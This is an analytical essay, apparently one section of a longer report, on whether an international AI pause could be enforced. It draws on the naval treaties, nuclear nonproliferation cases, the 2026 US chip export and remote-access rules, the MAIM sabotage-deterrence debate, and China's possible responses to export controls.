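Some sceptics expect a pause to end with a burst of progress, as developers use the chips and ideas that accumulated while it lasted. The naval treaties that limited battleships until the end of 1936 offer a rough test. If countries tend to catch up after a limit ends, their navies should have grown unusually fast from 1937.

Figures for the total tonnage of many countries' navies seem to show such a surge in the United States and perhaps Italy, but not in the other major naval powers. But the data are too unreliable to settle the question, even for the United States. They mix warships with support ships and active ships with reserve ships, and some of the totals appear to be wrong by a factor of ten.

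The American navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945, by the same figures. The Second World War explains this growth much better than the end of the treaties does, because the United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan whether or not a treaty had limited it beforehand.

The sceptics have a better argument in the kinds of ships the United States built. It completed about 140 aircraft carriers during the war, most of them small, but only ten battleships. Aircraft had improved a lot while the treaties were in force, which made carriers far more useful. Better chips and training methods could similarly make AI development faster after a pause than before it, even if nobody trained a frontier model during the pause.

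The naval treaties also limited the ships themselves, so countries couldn't legally stockpile battleships. A pause that stopped training but not chip production would let countries stockpile the chips they needed for a restart. The lack of a clear surge in most navies is therefore more reassuring about a pause that also caps chip production than about one that doesn't.

Even a rapid restart probably wouldn't make up all the lost time, so a pause could still delay superintelligence. But developers would pass through the most dangerous stages faster, with less time to test each new system before training the next.

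## Why restrictions bind smaller states more than great powers

Superpowers have more ways around restrictions than most countries because they have domestic factories, trained experts and spare capacity. Sceptics of an AI pause therefore dismiss the example of Iran, which other countries have kept from building a nuclear weapon for more than twenty years. Nuclear history partly supports the sceptics, because the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb despite attempts to hold them back. But Pakistan and North Korea got it too, so a country's size doesn't fully explain whether restrictions work.

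### Who got the bomb

| Country | What other countries did | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Kept designs secret and bought up uranium | 1949 |
| China | Withdrew advisers (the Soviet Union, 1960) | 1964 |
| Pakistan | Imposed sanctions and export controls, with long gaps | 1998 |
| North Korea | Imposed sanctions and negotiated | 2006 |
| Iraq | Bombed a reactor, then used war, sanctions and inspections | None |
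| Libya | Imposed sanctions, seized a shipment and struck a bargain | None |
| Iran | Used sanctions, sabotage, an agreement and air strikes | None by late 2026 |

The United States and Britain tried to slow the Soviet Union by buying up the world's best uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. But it found enough ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and its spies supplied an American bomb design. It tested a bomb in August 1949, a month after the CIA had estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date.

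That is a reason to be wary of forecasts that China won't have commercial EUV machines until the late 2030s. But the comparison has limits, because a lithography machine has to run all day for years, unlike a bomb, which has to work only once. Stolen plans also help less with such a complex machine.

China finished its bomb without the Soviet advisers, and only a few years after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A large state can put its best scientists and factories to work on one project even when most of its people are poor. In 1963, the US government approached the Soviet Union about stopping the Chinese programme, but the Soviets did not agree to help. The next year, the US decided not to attack the programme alone.

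*Seeking the Bomb*, a book by the political scientist Vipin Narang, calls the Soviet Union and China "sprinters", meaning countries that built nuclear weapons as fast as they could. Pakistan and North Korea were instead each sheltered by a stronger country that tolerated their programmes for its own reasons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States cared more about opposing the invasion than about Pakistan's bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the book. China sheltered North Korea, and Narang doubts that North Korea could have succeeded otherwise, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. North Korea could also have responded to an attack by shelling Seoul.

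Countries without a protector usually have to hide their nuclear weapons programmes, which slows them down. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), Narang says that secrecy makes a programme inefficient and gives other countries time to find it. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, for example, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret programme. It relied heavily on an old and wasteful way of enriching uranium, partly because the equipment attracted less attention. The programme ended after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and inspectors dismantled it.

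Libya had oil money but few of the engineers it needed to build nuclear weapons. It bought centrifuge parts from a Pakistani smuggling network and left many of them in their boxes. In 2003, after Western governments seized a shipment of parts, Libya gave up the programme in return for better relations and an end to sanctions.

Iran had more engineers than Libya and got much further. The UN's nuclear inspectors and Western governments think it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A 2015 agreement limited the purity of its uranium to 3.67 percent, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent purity, enough for as many as ten bombs. Going from 60 percent to the 90 percent used in weapons is a short step.

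Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and they went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the first strikes, but Iran has kept them away from the damaged sites since. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg story from November 2026, reports that inspectors still can't say where the 440 kilograms are. Iran is therefore better evidence that outsiders can delay a country than that they can stop it permanently. The attacks may have added to the delay, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the programme.

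### What separated the successes from the failures

In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro argue that a country needs both a reason and an opportunity to build the bomb. It has a reason if it faces a serious threat and lacks a reliable ally. It has an opportunity if its own forces, or an ally's, can deter others from attacking before the bomb is ready. A weak country therefore tends to succeed only if it has an unusual ally that is powerful but won't promise lasting protection and can't credibly threaten to abandon it at once.

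This explains the cases better than size or wealth does. Pakistan and North Korea were poorer than Libya, and Iraq had a larger industrial base than North Korea in some respects. But Iraq, Libya and Iran had neither a protector willing to fight for them nor enough military power to make an attack too dangerous. Industry mainly affected speed, since a country that could make its own parts was harder to cut off. Countries also needed time, which protectors gave them by deterring attacks.

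Industry and money should matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. All of Iran's highly enriched uranium weighs less than half a tonne, and a country could hide it in a tunnel. The secret training run in the earlier example needed about 150,000 chips and at least 60 megawatts of electricity. A small, poor country could hardly assemble that alone, however strong its army. It would need a protector that also supplied the chips.

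The other difference is that a few crude bombs can deter an attack, while a few old AI chips give a country little power over a rival with millions of new ones. That gap in chips would matter less during a pause, because the leading country's models would stop improving and a smaller project could eventually catch up.

### Countries that import their chips

Most countries import all their advanced AI chips, and almost all of those chips depend on American technology. The US government can therefore impose conditions on buyers who have never signed an agreement with it. One example is a rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026, effective three days later.

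The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the US government chose these five countries because of the risk that chips sent there would end up with Chinese companies. (BIS is the Commerce Department's export control agency.) Singapore and Malaysia have sizeable chip industries, but they mostly make older chips or package and test chips made elsewhere.

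American chip controls mainly target China. They used to apply to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia Blackwell chip could rent one in Southeast Asia. In the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, says the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

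A second part of the rule therefore applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or any of 21 other countries under US arms restrictions, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

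At 40 percent of top speed, 750 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, but 10^26 would take more than ten years. The threshold is low enough to stop a company that stays below it from training a frontier model, but too high to enforce the limit in the 2025 draft agreement. A company could try renting just under the threshold from several operators, but the rule counts linked data centres together, and unlinked ones would be hard to use for a single run.

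The US government also claims some authority over chips that have already left the factory. A foreign data centre needs permission if a change in its customers brings its existing chips under the rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and companies could lose access to American technology. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that licensing officials will consider how well each country enforces export controls.

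Friendly countries face this kind of pressure too. The rule also covers shipments to the United Arab Emirates, unless every organisation involved is approved. It restricts what fabs and packaging companies can ship for chip designers the US government hasn't approved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approval, because Israel isn't on the list of countries whose designers can use a simpler procedure.

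An earlier plan would have gone much further. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). Close partners would have had almost free access to chips, and countries such as China and Russia would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national limits on computing power. The government never enforced the rule and has now repealed it, but it shows that American officials thought they could ration AI chips for most countries without their consent.

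In November, shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres in his country would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. After it came out that month, China's commerce ministry instead threatened countermeasures. Malaysia could refuse to cooperate, but it would risk losing the chips its data centres need, and it has few ways to retaliate against the United States.

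Smaller countries may eventually have another supplier. For now, Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so it can't replace Nvidia elsewhere. If the Chinese shortage ends around 2030, as UBS expects, countries could buy Chinese chips to escape American restrictions. They would still depend on a superpower, so an agreement that included both the United States and China could bind them as tightly as before, but one without China might not.

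### Small countries with leverage, and Russia without it

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have more leverage than their size suggests because each controls something that the United States and China both need: processors and packaging in Taiwan, EUV machines in the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, and photoresist in Japan. If any one of them stopped supplying a superpower, that superpower's chip production would suffer within months or, at most, a few years.

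However, none of these countries could build frontier AI chips alone, since even ASML and TSMC depend on foreign parts and machines. These countries can therefore block others more easily than they can go ahead on their own.

They also rely on the United States for protection, which limits how far they can resist it. The US government used this dependence to press South Korea to abandon a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, and Taiwan to do the same in 1988. Both had enough industry to make progress towards a weapon, but neither could risk losing its protector. The Dutch government's objections to the MATCH Act show that American pressure causes friction with allies, and an ally can delay or weaken a restriction without openly refusing it. Still, none of these countries seems likely to defy a pause that both superpowers supported.

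Russia, by contrast, has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but very little advanced chipmaking. As of 2025, the most advanced chips its largest chipmaker, Mikron, could produce commercially were 90 nm, which leading companies reached around 2004. Russian companies had designed better processors, but they relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025, a Russian research centre completed a lithography machine for 350 nm chips, which leading fabs were making in the mid-1990s.

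A 90 nm chip has very roughly a hundredth as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's best chips. Russia therefore has no realistic way to make frontier AI chips for many years and would have to smuggle, rent or buy them. Export controls can keep Russia out of frontier AI about as well as they keep out a much smaller country. But if controls failed, nobody could safely bomb a Russian data centre the way Israel bombed Iraq's reactor.

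The sceptics' term "superpower" covers two separate advantages. An industrial base lets a country replace what others withhold, and a nuclear arsenal stops others from using force against it. Taiwan has much of the industrial base but no nuclear weapons, and Russia is a nuclear power without such a base. Only the United States and China have a lot of both.

### Whether threats could make a great power stop

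If a great power refused to pause, its rivals might still try to stop it by force. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return.

MAIM starts from the assumption that a great power would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. Each power would therefore threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to building one. It might begin with spying and secret interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If each side expected sabotage to stop its project before completion,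 neither would try to win outright.

The three also want to make the threats less dangerous. Governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. Hendrycks and a colleague now give a specific red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the idea into three claims and gives rough odds for each. He imagines China threatening an American project, though the roles could be reversed:

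- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The product would be 15 percent if each number were ten points lower, and 39 percent if each were ten points higher. Six months is much shorter than the pauses most advocates want, so the odds of enforcing a five-year pause this way should be lower.

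One objection to MAIM is that nobody would know when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, unlike progress in AI. A country could gradually hand its research over to AI systems, with no single step that seemed to justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the 2025 draft agreement, finds the reasoning circular. Supporters of MAIM hope that threats will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs something like those inspections to know when to threaten.

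Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The grid example is only partly convincing, because a government might not notice a rival's automated research the way everyone would notice a national blackout.

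Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could return to an earlier copy after an attack. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

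Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a determined country, but argue that it would still help because the country would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres. They also think states could block the supply chain for the best chips for months or years. This reply is reasonable if the aim is delay, but it is much weaker than the original promise that a project would fail. A country that expected to lose only a few months might accept the delay for a chance at supremacy.

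The most serious objection is that the threats could start a war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research obsessively and misreads it. Protecting data centres could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

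Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would be just as tense without their proposal, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would reduce the tension. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it was complete. The comparison shows the problem with using MAIM against a great power. The United States and Israel could bomb Iran twice because Iran couldn't destroy their cities in return, and even then they lost track of its uranium. China could respond to an attack on its data centres with missiles, and would presumably expel any inspectors.

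Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. These plans would probably make war less likely than MAIM would, but they would make a pause harder to enforce, because dispersed and hidden data centres are difficult to inspect.

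MIRI would keep the threats but tie them to activities that are easier to detect, such as building advanced chip factories or gathering many chips in one place. A government could then act on better evidence, years before a dangerous system existed. This is close to a pause backed by force, and it would be safer than waiting for automated research to begin. But a superpower would have to give up a major industry under threat of attack, and no great power has accepted such a demand from an equal in peacetime.

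Restrictions may keep Russia from building superintelligence without keeping it from attacking someone else's project. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason than China to commit sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

One great power could probably delay another by months through sabotage, but not hold it back for years without a serious risk of war. Threats seem more useful for backing up an agreement than for replacing one, because a country that had accepted clear limits and inspections would know what would provoke a response.

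### How China can answer export controls

Export controls put less pressure on a rival than sabotage does, and they don't normally lead to war. China can respond to them in ways that Malaysia or Brazil can't.

A great power can look for gaps in the rules through its many companies, trading partners and intermediaries. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure space in overseas data centres before the November rule. An Institute for Progress estimate, cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, is that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

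If the rule removed that quarter completely, and the computing power needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, better methods would make up for the loss in about three months. Making up for the loss of a third would take about four and a half months. The effect on leading developers could be larger, because the rented chips include some of the most powerful ones available to them.

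China can also retaliate, most obviously by cutting off minerals. It didn't do so immediately in November. It extended the suspension of its ban on several minerals days after threatening countermeasures. This kept its best threat available for later talks.

That threat, and the size of the Chinese market, give China a chance to bargain. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, compiled from Singaporean news reports, says Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits. Asked about divisions in his administration over China, he said he didn't want to insult the country just before visiting. He also suggested Nvidia might be able to sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Brazil and Thailand have much less chance of winning such concessions.

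Because of these responses, controls on China leak and sometimes lapse. To restrict China during a pause, a coalition would have to keep controls in place in every country that supplies an essential part, through several elections and trade disputes.

### Whether controls delay a rival or spur it on

Export controls also give China a reason to replace foreign technology, which is probably its most important response. Critics say this makes the controls self-defeating. Supporters reply that China wanted to replace foreign chips anyway and that the controls at least slow it down.

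The best historical evidence that restrictions cause delay comes from the Soviet Union. From 1949, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to it through a group called CoCom. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and almost unlimited money for military projects, and it copied American computers and smuggled in Western equipment. Yet in the 1980s it was still several years behind in chips, and by many estimates close to a decade. It had been able to match American nuclear weapons within a few years, but it never caught up in chipmaking, which changed quickly and depended on thousands of specialised suppliers.

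CoCom only partly explains why the Soviet Union lagged, since central planning also gave Soviet factories little incentive to improve. China has already done better than the Soviet Union did, as one would expect given its competitive private companies, huge domestic market and much larger role in world trade.

In 2015, the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. The next year, China introduced a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese processors. The ban probably strengthened the government's determination, but it didn't create the machine, because engineers had already been working on Sunway processors for years. The example also concerns one computer, not a supply of chips for a whole industry.

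The evidence from recent controls is mixed too. YMTC and other Chinese fabs now buy far more domestic equipment than they did before the 2022 controls. The controls probably caused this, since Chinese fabs had previously avoided domestic tools. But SMIC still has no EUV machines, and Huawei's chips remain years behind Nvidia's.

These results are compatible. Controls seem to speed up substitution where China already has a product that almost works, because they give that product customers. Etching tools are the clearest case. Where no Chinese product is close, as with EUV, new customers don't help much for years, and the main effect is delay. Controls with large gaps may cause little delay and little substitution. A former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claims that several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, trained their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. If so, they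 avoided part of the delay and had less reason to buy from Huawei.

American companies have argued that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American chips. Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, saying it would backfire, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly said that more sales to China would benefit the United States. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but the argument isn't absurd, because a country that relies on foreign chips is easier to cut off later.

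To see what this would mean for a pause, suppose China needs 12 years of full effort to replace foreign lithography machines, but would work at half that pace if it could import them. If a complete cut-off came six years from now, China would then be six years from independence with controls in the meantime, and nine years without them.

But in the second case China would also have spent six years buying EUV machines and the chips made with them, and it could keep using those after the cut-off, at least until they broke down. During a pause, the danger from a stock of several million good chips would outweigh the benefit of three extra years of Chinese dependence, because the frontier would not be advancing. For lithography and AI chips, the benefit of delaying China therefore seems to outweigh the harm of pushing it to develop substitutes. For etching and deposition tools, which China was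 close to making itself, the United States may have given up future leverage for a fairly short delay.
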